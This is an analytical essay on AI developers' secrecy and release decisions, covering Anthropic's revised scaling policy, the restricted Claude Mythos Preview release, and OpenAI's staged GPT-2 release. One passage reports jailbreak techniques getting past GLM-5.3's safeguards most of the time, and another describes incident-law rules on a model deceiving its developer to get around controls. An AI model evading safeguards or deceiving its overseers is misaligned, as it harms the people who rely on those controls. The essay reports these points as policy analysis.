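Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and perhaps fall behind, or keep it on paper and use the exception when necessary, which would tempt it to argue that each extra risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they preferred. They had never thought a pause likely, so they felt they had lost less than other critics. They welcomed the new risk reports, due every three to six months, though Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. They also noted that a company that blames a collective action problem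 should push harder for regulation than Anthropic does.

Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. He objects that people had relied on the promise, some of them in deciding whether to support Anthropic. His objection can be fair even if version 3.0 is the better policy, because what Anthropic owed to people who believed the promise is a separate question from what it should do next.

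Anthropic's internal plans from 2023 to 2025 would show whether it took its promise to pause seriously. A company that expects it may have to stop work for months needs to plan how to pay its staff, what to tell investors and which research to continue. If Anthropic made no such plans, the promise was probably never as firm as it sounded. It would also help to know whether the proposal to drop the promise came when a model was approaching a threshold that Anthropic couldn't meet.

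The company's future conduct will be another test. Williams and Freund explain that under the new policy, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If it gains a clear lead and still doesn't adopt them, competition wasn't the real obstacle. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. Anthropic's defenders could likewise say now how large a lead should make it slow down.

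### Kokotajlo's change of mind about secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, used to think that openness about building AGI would be bad for humanity because he feared it would cause an intense race that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He reversed his position in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months, which would leave only a few dozen people responsible for checking whether it was safe. He guessed that AI companies were already taking three to nine months to announce a new capability.

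Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, he listed the beliefs he had abandoned:

- He had expected rivals to race harder after a company announced a milestone. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless.
- He had thought of openness too simply. He now wants the public to know what the best systems can do, and thousands of outside researchers to study them under monitoring, while the weights stay secret.
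- He had thought that good people should build AGI first to keep bad people from seizing power with it. He now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while it was kept secret from Congress. He said he wasn't confident in any of this, and was even less confident in his specific proposals.

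Listing these beliefs is useful mainly because readers can then test them one at a time. Google's hurried response to ChatGPT is already some evidence against the belief about rivals, though Kokotajlo is concerned more with research than with products. If Google's internal plans showed that its research had sped up too, he would have a reason to return at least partly to his old view. The same question matters to Anthropic, which gave up its promise to pause largely because it expects rivals to keep going.

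Kokotajlo says much less about what changed his mind. He doesn't name any event or measurement that convinced him rivals were racing at full speed, and he could have made the comparison with the Manhattan Project when he still favoured secrecy. One reader also doubted that his new policy would achieve its aim, arguing that whoever chooses the AI's goals would still hold the power and that no reliable method exists for letting humanity choose them together.

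Kokotajlo has no laboratory to run and no product to delay, so he lost little by changing his mind in public beyond the embarrassment of admitting an error. A suspicious reader could add that openness now suits him, since he left OpenAI in 2024 and has to judge the company from outside. He says the essay had been in his drafts for about a year when he published it. Notes from before he left OpenAI that make the same argument would be strong evidence that his reasons changed before his interests did.

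## Evidence that can still tell the views apart

Notes from before Kokotajlo left OpenAI would be strong evidence because he could hardly have written them if he had changed his mind only after leaving. Historians and political scientists look for evidence like this when they study a single event that nobody can rerun. In this method, which they call process tracing, they work out the chain of events each explanation implies, then look for traces of every link in letters, minutes, budgets and interviews.

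### Four tests for a single case

In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four tests. The tests differ in how probable the evidence is if an explanation is right and how probable it is if the explanation is wrong.

A hypothetical laboratory refuses to sell access to a new model. Its main reason could be fear of misuse or fear that competitors would copy the model. The probabilities in the table are invented.

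| Test | Evidence | Probability if it feared misuse | Probability if it feared copying | If investigators find it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The project's leader had written about misuse before | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 for misuse | 1.5 to 1 for copying |
| Hoop | Before deciding, staff studied how criminals might use the model | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 for misuse | 10 to 1 for copying |
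| Smoking gun | An earlier memo turns down a profitable sale because of a misuse test | 30% | 2% | 15 to 1 for misuse | 1.4 to 1 for copying |
| Doubly decisive | The laboratory starts selling access once it has filters that stop misuse but not copying | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 for misuse | 19 to 1 for copying |

A straw in the wind barely changes how likely an explanation is, whether or not it is found. An explanation that fails a hoop test is much less likely to be true, but passing adds little support, since a laboratory worried about copying might also study misuse. Finding a smoking gun matters much more than not finding one. Few laboratories would write such a memo even if they sincerely feared misuse, so its absence means little, but someone who started at even odds and then read one should be 94% confident in the misuse explanation. Doubly decisive evidence, which is rare, settles the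 question whether the explanation passes or fails.

The last column assumes that investigators can see all the laboratory's files. If they see only a random tenth, finding no study of misuse favours the copying explanation by about 1.05 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

The probabilities are guesses, and people can argue about them as much as about the original question. It helps if both sides write theirs down before anyone looks at the evidence. If the critics say that 90% of laboratories that feared copying would also have studied misuse, everyone knows in advance that finding the study won't change any minds, and they can look for evidence that might.

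### Which kinds of evidence discriminate most

Private documents from the time of the decision are usually the best evidence of why people acted and what they knew. Hindsight can't have affected them, and people often write things in them that they would never say in public, as the documents from Musk's lawsuit show. A single memo can be conclusive. But outsiders rarely see such documents unless somebody sues, and then lawyers choose the extracts.

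Unlike a developer's own files, rivals' archives can show whether a rival was already racing, as the German and Soviet records eventually did. Historians had to wait for the Second World War to end and the Soviet Union to collapse before they could read those records, so people arguing about AI today will mostly have to manage without such records.

A leak can be a natural experiment, an event the researcher didn't arrange that changes one thing and leaves most others as they were. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Hobbyists soon had a version running on laptops. That was good evidence that secrecy had been holding back development outside the company. It was poorer evidence about danger, because LLaMA probably wasn't capable enough to help criminals much. Leaks would rank higher as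 evidence if they happened more often and involved more dangerous models.

The time others take to replicate a withheld result is a hoop test for secrecy. If a rival reproduces the result in two weeks, secrecy protected the public from that rival for at most two weeks. A long delay doesn't prove that the secret was worth keeping, since the result may have been harmless. Replication times also depend on whether the laboratory announced the result. Even if the method is withheld, rivals learn from an announcement that the result is possible, so they catch up sooner than if the laboratory had said nothing.

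Comparisons between laboratories that made different choices are weaker evidence, because the laboratories also differ in staff, customers and models, and one laboratory's caution can protect another's users. Unless the difference in outcomes is very large, comparing a single pair of laboratories will seldom favour either view by more than about 2 to 1.

A single forecast recorded in advance is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because most individual outcomes are compatible with both views. Forecasts become much more informative over dozens of questions, and unlike the other kinds of evidence, anyone can start producing them today.

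The table shows what each side should expect to find if it is right.

| Strategy | Where to look | If its defenders are right | If its critics are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Time until others match the result | Long enough to prepare, and people use it to prepare | Too short to prepare, or people waste it |
| Secrecy | Misuse after a leak or a similar public release | It rises soon afterwards and relies on the new capability | It hardly changes |
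| Secrecy | Files from before the decision | Staff describe a particular danger and compare ways to reduce it | Staff mostly discuss competitors or publicity |
| Racing | Rivals' budgets and schedules | They stay the same after the newcomer appears | They speed up after the newcomer appears |
| Racing | What the developer does with a lead | It delays products to finish safety work | It spends the lead on the next product |
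| Insider positioning | Minutes of major decisions | The company gives up something valuable after an insider objects | The company takes the insider's advice only when that is cheap |
| Insider positioning | Safety work after the insiders leave | It declines more than at similar companies whose insiders stayed | It continues much as before |

People can be right about one row and wrong about another. For example, if a developer joined a race that was already at full speed and then wasted its lead, the critics would be wrong about the rivals but right about the developer.

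### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

We can try some of these tests on secrecy while the evidence is fresh, using a decision Anthropic made in 2026. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive use.

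Anthropic gave its reason in its announcement that day, predicting that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and warning that the fallout "could be severe" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, explained that the company had wanted to give trusted security teams a head start over attackers.

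This public reason is only a straw in the wind about Anthropic's motive. A company that was short of computing power, or that wanted publicity for a frightening new model, could have said the same thing. But the reason does make clear what the restriction had to achieve, so an investigator can trace the process link by link:

1. Security teams had to get the model well before attackers had anything similar.
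2. They had to find flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.
3. Maintainers, the people who look after each program, had to fix those flaws in time.
4. Users had to install the fixes.
5. Attackers who later obtained similar models had to do less damage as a result.

#### How soon others caught up

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, caught up almost immediately. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had ever seen. By June, a version of GPT-5.5 built for security work was beating Anthropic's later model, Mythos 5, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

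Attackers hadn't necessarily caught up, because OpenAI restricts access too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building attacks. The head start ended when people could get a similar model without anyone's permission. Such a model is usually open-weight, so anyone can download its weights and then remove its safeguards.

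The Chinese company Z.ai supplied the leading candidate, GLM-5.3, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai judged the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks after announcing it, to test and strengthen the safeguards. The weights therefore became available almost five months after Anthropic's announcement.

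Opinions differ on whether GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview by then. Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparably capable models "have now arrived". Epoch AI's figures suggest it was close but still behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts the best open-weight model level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives scores on Epoch's cyber index of 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, but notes that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the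 leading models.

The lag also depends on what people measure. AISI compared an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, with closed models on two kinds of cyber test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at general capability instead.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on attacks across a simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
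| Lee and Barry | The best open-weight model in October, on a cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | The best open-weight model on 3 December, on general capability | 93 days |

Some of this variation comes from how people count. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Lee and Barry count back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been available for about seven weeks. Counting back from the release of the weights instead would reduce their figure to about five months.

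Benchmarks also leave out things that matter to attackers. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. Price also matters. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A criminal might prefer a weaker model at that price.

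We can still use the lag to test roughly whether the restriction slowed anyone down. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to the public, and AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed them by four to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 seems to be only slightly longer, if at all, so there is little sign that withholding Mythos Preview made it harder for others to build something similar. AISI had warned in the summer that its figures couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump, and Z.ai came close to repeating it within weeks.

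This matters less to Anthropic's argument than it would to an argument for keeping research secret, because Anthropic expected others to catch up and aimed only to let security teams go first. The first step of its argument therefore holds, and the head start lasted about five months or a little longer. But an ordinary commercial release might have given attackers less than it seems, because Anthropic could have kept its safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques for getting past safeguards worked against GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. If similar protection was ready in April, the restriction gained less than the five months suggest. Internal test results from that spring would show whether it was ready.

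#### How much the delay allowed people to fix

Fasano and colleagues report that the programme's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some of these flaws would have been found anyway. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many such bugs without these models. To measure how much the models added, investigators could give security teams with older tools a sample of the same programs and count how many of the same flaws they find.

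The number of flaws found doesn't establish the third link, because a flaw stays open until a maintainer fixes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security teams had reported 5,000 flaws by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, and maintainers had fixed 200, or 4%.

Suppose also that attackers with a similar model would independently discover 500 of the 5,000. If maintainers had fixed flaws at random, about 20 of those 500 would already be fixed. If maintainers had started with the most dangerous flaws, the fixes could have prevented much more harm. A count of fixes doesn't distinguish a flaw in a forgotten tool from one that exposes millions of computers. Investigators could instead rank the real flaws by severity without looking at which ones maintainers had fixed, then compare the ranking with the list of fixes.

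Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The fourth link therefore needs separate evidence, and the number of computers running the corrected software when GLM-5.3 arrived is more informative than the number of flaws fixed.

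If maintainers turn out to have fixed few flaws in time, supporters of the restriction can say that a few fixes are better than none, and that security teams learned how to work with such models. Critics can say that Anthropic should have expected its model to find flaws faster than anyone could fix them. To judge the critics' claim, we would need to know what Anthropic's staff believed in April about how quickly maintainers worked, and whether they had asked any maintainers. If the staff expected only a few hundred fixes and thought even that was worthwhile, a low count wouldn't show that they had misjudged.

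#### What happened when the head start ended

Like a leak, Z.ai's release made a similar capability available to everyone on a date that Anthropic didn't choose. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, used it to test the warnings from April. A few weeks before the end of October, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview with open weights. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that people who warned about open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and were going to be wrong.

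Then a series of critical vulnerabilities became public in what people called "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft. Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October and largely stood by his view, though he was nervous about it. He said he should have been more specific about what he meant by "fine". He thought the world was in a period when technology companies have to work extra hard, rather than one when public infrastructure stops working.

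The people who gave the warnings hadn't been specific either. Lambert quotes Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, as saying in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Neither Wiblin's phrase nor Anthropic's "severe" specifies how many attacks or how much damage would count, so both sides can see a bad month for computer security as confirmation. Security teams with AI tools would have disclosed many flaws even if no criminal had downloaded the model. If people who feared open models gave a 70% chance to a wave of serious disclosures soon after GLM-5.3's release, and people who didn't gave it 50%, the wave favours the first group by only 1.4 to 1.

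Lambert also compared the restriction with publishing the weights of Mythos Preview, which makes the restriction look good if the danger was real and needless if it wasn't. Almost nobody was proposing to publish them. Anthropic could more realistically have sold access with safeguards, admitted many more security teams, or waited until maintainers had more staff. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, when it launched GLM-5.3, argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, not only those whom a few companies select. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. Both points are reasonable, and researchers could weigh them by comparing how quickly small projects with and without access to Mythos Preview fixed their flaws.

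Comparing Z.ai's two-week delay with Anthropic's longer restriction would be less helpful, because GLM-5.3 came out after security teams had worked for months with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If it did little damage, that might be because the danger was small or because those teams had already fixed the worst vulnerabilities.

Server logs could help distinguish between these explanations. Cybersecurity is unusual in that some averted harms leave a trace, because an attacker who tries to exploit a flaw that has been fixed leaves a record of the failed attempt. Investigators could take the flaws that Glasswing participants fixed before the end of August and count later attempts to exploit them. Thousands of failed attempts by attackers who had found the flaws independently would be strong evidence that the head start had prevented attacks. If attackers mostly used other flaws, or succeeded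 because users hadn't installed the fixes, the programme probably achieved little. Investigators would have to exclude attackers who learned of the flaws from the published fixes, since the programme itself had revealed the flaws to them.

The evidence so far supports Anthropic's forecast that others would soon catch up, and it shows that security teams got a head start. It's not yet clear whether the head start made people safer.

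### Records that would make today's bets easier to score

A page of predictions written in April would have made the release of Mythos Preview much easier to judge. With invented numbers, it might have given a 70% chance of an equally capable open-weight model within eight months, and a 60% chance that maintainers would have fixed at least half of the most serious flaws by then. It would also have listed the alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them, and a failure criterion, such as "if maintainers have fixed less than a fifth, the restriction has failed as a head start". Lambert could have written a similar page about what he would count as "fine".

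Someone can then score the probabilities, often with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, people get the lowest average penalty by giving the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and about 0.27 for saying 95%.

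An accurate forecaster can still choose badly, so the record should also include the alternatives and an estimate of how much harm each would have done.

Companies that fear such records would help attackers or competitors could seal them instead of publishing them. A company can give a file to an outside archive and publish the file's hash, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. The hash doesn't reveal what the file contains, but even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. When the archive opens the file in, say, five years, anyone can use the hash to check that nobody has rewritten it. The company should have to list every file it seals, since otherwise it could seal ten contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true.

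The public still has to wait for sealed files to be opened, so outside reviewers should see some of them earlier. Anthropic has adopted part of this idea in the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company will review certain earlier decisions to use models internally in its regular risk reports. It will disclose where it has removed material from the public version and try to explain why briefly. Outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI in 2017 would have broken this rule.

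This arrangement has two weaknesses. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information. Under the policy, reviewers also judge whether earlier decisions look reasonable in light of what has come out since, which invites hindsight bias. They could reduce this bias by writing down their opinion of each decision from the original file before reading about the result.

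### What incident reports can add

Some records no longer depend on a company's willingness to share them. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A report written within days is less likely to be distorted by hindsight than an interview five years later. Because all large developers must use the same definitions, the reports could also help investigators compare laboratories that made different choices.

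Near misses would be especially useful evidence, but California's law covers few of them. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Reports go to the state's emergency services office, which will publish only anonymised summaries, so the public won't be able to tell which laboratory had which incident.

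Raw counts could also mislead the officials who do see them. If one laboratory monitors all its models' activity and notices 80% of incidents, and another notices 20%, the first will report twice as many incidents even if it has half as many. Developers should therefore state in each report how they found the incident and how much activity they were monitoring at the time.

### Writing for the auditor

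People who expect their records to be audited write them with the auditor in mind. After seeing Brockman's private journal in court, a sensible executive will keep fewer journals. Staff may discuss competitors by telephone and put only their safety concerns in writing. They may also choose failure criteria they are sure not to meet.

This objection is right about individual documents. The smoking-gun memo is one that 30% of laboratories that feared misuse would write, compared with only 2% of those that feared copying. If both kinds expect outsiders to read their files, the figures might rise to 60% and 15%, and the memo would then favour the misuse explanation by 4 to 1 instead of 15 to 1. It would still be better evidence than a press release, but much weaker than the same memo in older files, which were written more candidly.

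A numerical forecast is harder to fake than a stated motive. Nobody can check a company's claim that it cares deeply about security, but if it predicts that maintainers will probably fix half the flaws by December, the prediction will turn out right or wrong whether or not the company was sincere. Outsiders can also see immediately if it has chosen a lenient failure criterion. In its 2024 review of the first year of its scaling policy, Anthropic listed several lapses and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. It had finished some evaluations three days late, and some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which could make a model look safer than it was. Because Anthropic published these facts, readers who suspect it of judging itself kindly can dispute its verdict.

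Investigators should also give more weight to records that staff need for their own work. A company can easily write a memo to impress an auditor, but it won't order thousands of chips or leave a team without a manager for that purpose. If it says it is prepared to delay a model by six months, its budget should show how it would pay for the delay.

Candour also depends on what happens to people who write honestly. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty. AI companies have no similar protection for honest internal forecasts. A memo that gives a 10% chance of serious harm from a release could be the best evidence that a laboratory thought carefully about it, but could also be used against the laboratory in court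 if the harm occurs. Unless lawmakers protect such estimates, company lawyers will advise staff not to write them down.

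## The delayed release of GPT-2, judged by these tests

OpenAI gave its reasons on the day it withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, and it followed up with three reports that year. This makes the decision easier to examine than most cases of secrecy. However, OpenAI published no probability of harm when it withheld the model, and OpenAI and one of the people who made the decision now disagree about its purpose.

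### What OpenAI withheld and why

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs, and it set records on a range of language tests. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, also openly described the model's limits. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

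OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It also wanted to give AI researchers time to discuss what they should publish. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and said it might turn out to be wrong. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped few would do so at first. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

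Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people could use the technology for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he thought would take "one or two years".

### The staged releases

| Month in 2019 | Largest model OpenAI had made public | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Published the technical paper |
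| May | 355 million | 23% | Began sharing the two larger models with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published its six-month review |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published the code and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

The August review, which came out on time, included a Cornell study of how easily GPT-2 fooled people. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

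In November OpenAI gave the medium model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI felt more comfortable releasing the full model. This reasoning is fair for a single release, but a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can make many small increases without ever asking whether the total is acceptable.

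Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model, though it had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

OpenAI's detection tool caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 articles are machine-written, and a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It catches 95 of the machine-written ones but also flags 4,995 genuine articles. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch nearly all the machine-written ones and flag only about 100 genuine articles.

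### Copies and complaints

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the work had taken him 200 hours and €600–800, plus computing power donated by Google. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

He changed his mind after others argued with him. He also learned, with OpenAI's help, that his copy was poor. In *Addendum* he reported that it scored 109 on a test where lower is better and GPT-2 scored 8.6. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, but thought releasing it would undermine his message.

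Two master's students at Brown University did much better in August, although neither had worked on language models before. Google again supplied the cloud computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. They reported results similar to GPT-2's on most datasets and published the weights. They argued that many other people could also replicate GPT-2, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

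By then OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some were as cautious as OpenAI. The company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a similar model built to study fake news, both adopted staged releases.

Other researchers were angry. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that many academics called the danger overblown or the warnings disingenuous, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication ran an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing it but left open whether OpenAI should have. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

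Critics complained that the delayed release harmed research because nobody could check OpenAI's results without its code and training details. *How to Share Dangerous AI* makes this complaint and then notes that the Brown students replicated the model anyway. Leahy's experience supports the complaint better. He had to guess parts of OpenAI's training set-up, and he blamed his model's weakness on differences between that set-up and his own. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with questions and failed.

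### OpenAI and Brundage disagree

In its March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI described the delay as an exercise in "outsized caution", meant as practice for a sudden leap to AGI. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, objected publicly. Nolan quotes him asking which part of the decision had been based on expecting such a leap, and answering "None of it." Brundage called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, OpenAI's current practice of releasing systems and learning from how people use them.

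He also argued that the caution wasn't necessarily disproportionate beforehand just because GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. According to The Decoder, he said many safety experts had appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time. He worried that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

OpenAI seems to have edited its statement. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version that called the caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems and said that OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current version uses "outsized" and "initially didn't release" instead. "Outsized" is milder, but still implies that OpenAI was more careful than the model seemed to require. Adding "initially" corrects a mistake.

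The 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the main point. It doesn't mention AGI or a sudden leap. The four misuses were things people might soon do with GPT-2 or a slightly better model, and OpenAI expected performance to keep improving with more data and computing power. But OpenAI quoted its charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing in future, and added that these concerns might grow over time. So OpenAI is right that it was partly practising for later models, though practice is just as useful if the danger grows gradually.

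A recollection from before the dispute supports the same conclusion. In his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that OpenAI's staff were already studying how models improve with size, and saw in GPT-2 "all the successors to it" that they could build by scaling it up. It sounds as if they expected steady improvement more than a leap.

The public record can't prove "none of it". Ilya Sutskever, another author of the announcement, had cited the danger of a hard takeoff in his 2016 email about openness. He may still have been thinking of it in 2019, and a public announcement might well have left out such a speculative worry. Suppose there was a 50% chance of leaving it out if it had influenced the decision, and a 95% chance if it hadn't. The omission is then only 1.9 times as likely if Brundage is right as if he is wrong. With Clark's account added, it seems about 85% likely that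 the prospect of a hard takeoff was at most a minor reason for the delay.

Brundage's claim about iterative deployment is only partly right. In February 2019 OpenAI promised another discussion but did not commit to releasing larger models. The phrase "staged release" first appears in its May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's stance. By November OpenAI was already referring to its "original staged release plan". By 2025 it had also come to regard releasing a model as a way to make the next one safer, whereas in February 2019 it considered withholding the model safer. OpenAI's approach from May 2019 onwards resembles its current practice much more closely than its February approach did.

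### Was the delay prudent?

The February decision was probably prudent (about 75% confidence). Nobody had experience with a public model this good at writing, and withholding the weights was easier to reverse than publishing them. OpenAI also set a date for reviewing the decision and showed drafts of the announcement to outsiders, including the law professor Ryan Calo and the AI governance scholar Allan Dafoe.

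OpenAI's evidence was thin, however. Clark now thinks that it should have done more experiments to support each prediction of misuse. For example, it warned about impersonation without testing whether GPT-2 was good at it. It also gave some news outlets access to a demonstration in February, but didn't announce until May that it was sharing the larger models with outside researchers. Sharing the full model with a few security researchers from the start was an obvious alternative, and would have produced better evidence sooner.

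The case for waiting also depends on how quickly OpenAI expected others to copy the model. If a delay that prevents half of all misuse becomes worthwhile at a 4% chance of misuse, then one that prevents only a tenth, because others will soon have a copy, becomes worthwhile only at 20%. OpenAI admitted that copies were possible but didn't estimate when they would appear.

Mowshowitz thinks the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. He says the point of iterative deployment is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off. OpenAI couldn't turn off a model people had already downloaded, but it could still withhold the next size, which was a good reason to release the smallest one first.

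The delay after August is harder to defend as a safety measure. The Brown students had published their weights by then, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that other developers had released even larger models. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the AI community a test case of a complete staged release. That was a reasonable purpose, and the extra two months probably did little harm, but there is about an 80% chance that they protected almost nobody.

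### What would have happened without it?

The natural counterfactual is that OpenAI published the full model on 14 February. This requires only a small change to history, since the weights were ready and publishing them was normal practice.

In that world, everyone would have had a model of this quality about six months earlier than they did. The Brown copy effectively ended the delay, so counting until November exaggerates its length. The six months mattered mostly to people without much money. A government that wanted to automate propaganda could easily have spent $50,000 on a copy, and the public would probably never have heard about it.

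Clark suspects that the delay provoked some of the replications by making more people want to prove OpenAI wrong. His examples are OpenGPT-2, Grover and CTRL, a large model that the software company Salesforce released in September.

The first example is convincing, since the Brown team wrote that they wanted to replicate the full model because OpenAI hadn't released it. CTRL is less convincing, because it had new features and Salesforce might have built it anyway. The chip company Nvidia had also trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, so developers were moving to larger models for other reasons too. Even if a full release had led to fewer replications, it wouldn't have reduced access, since anyone could have downloaded the original. If Clark is right, the delay lost OpenAI some goodwill, but it didn't make the model available any sooner than a full release would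 have.

The delay almost certainly had no lasting effect on who could build such a model, because the price of training one fell too fast for any company to keep the capability to itself. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most about $100,000 in 2019 and would have cost $500 or less five years later.

### Did it avert harm?

The delay probably prevented very little misuse (about 85% confidence). The full release in November is a useful test, because misuse should have risen soon afterwards if the full model had been dangerous. Clark wrote in 2024 that every misuse on OpenAI's list had eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He also thought the effects had so far been less serious than OpenAI expected.

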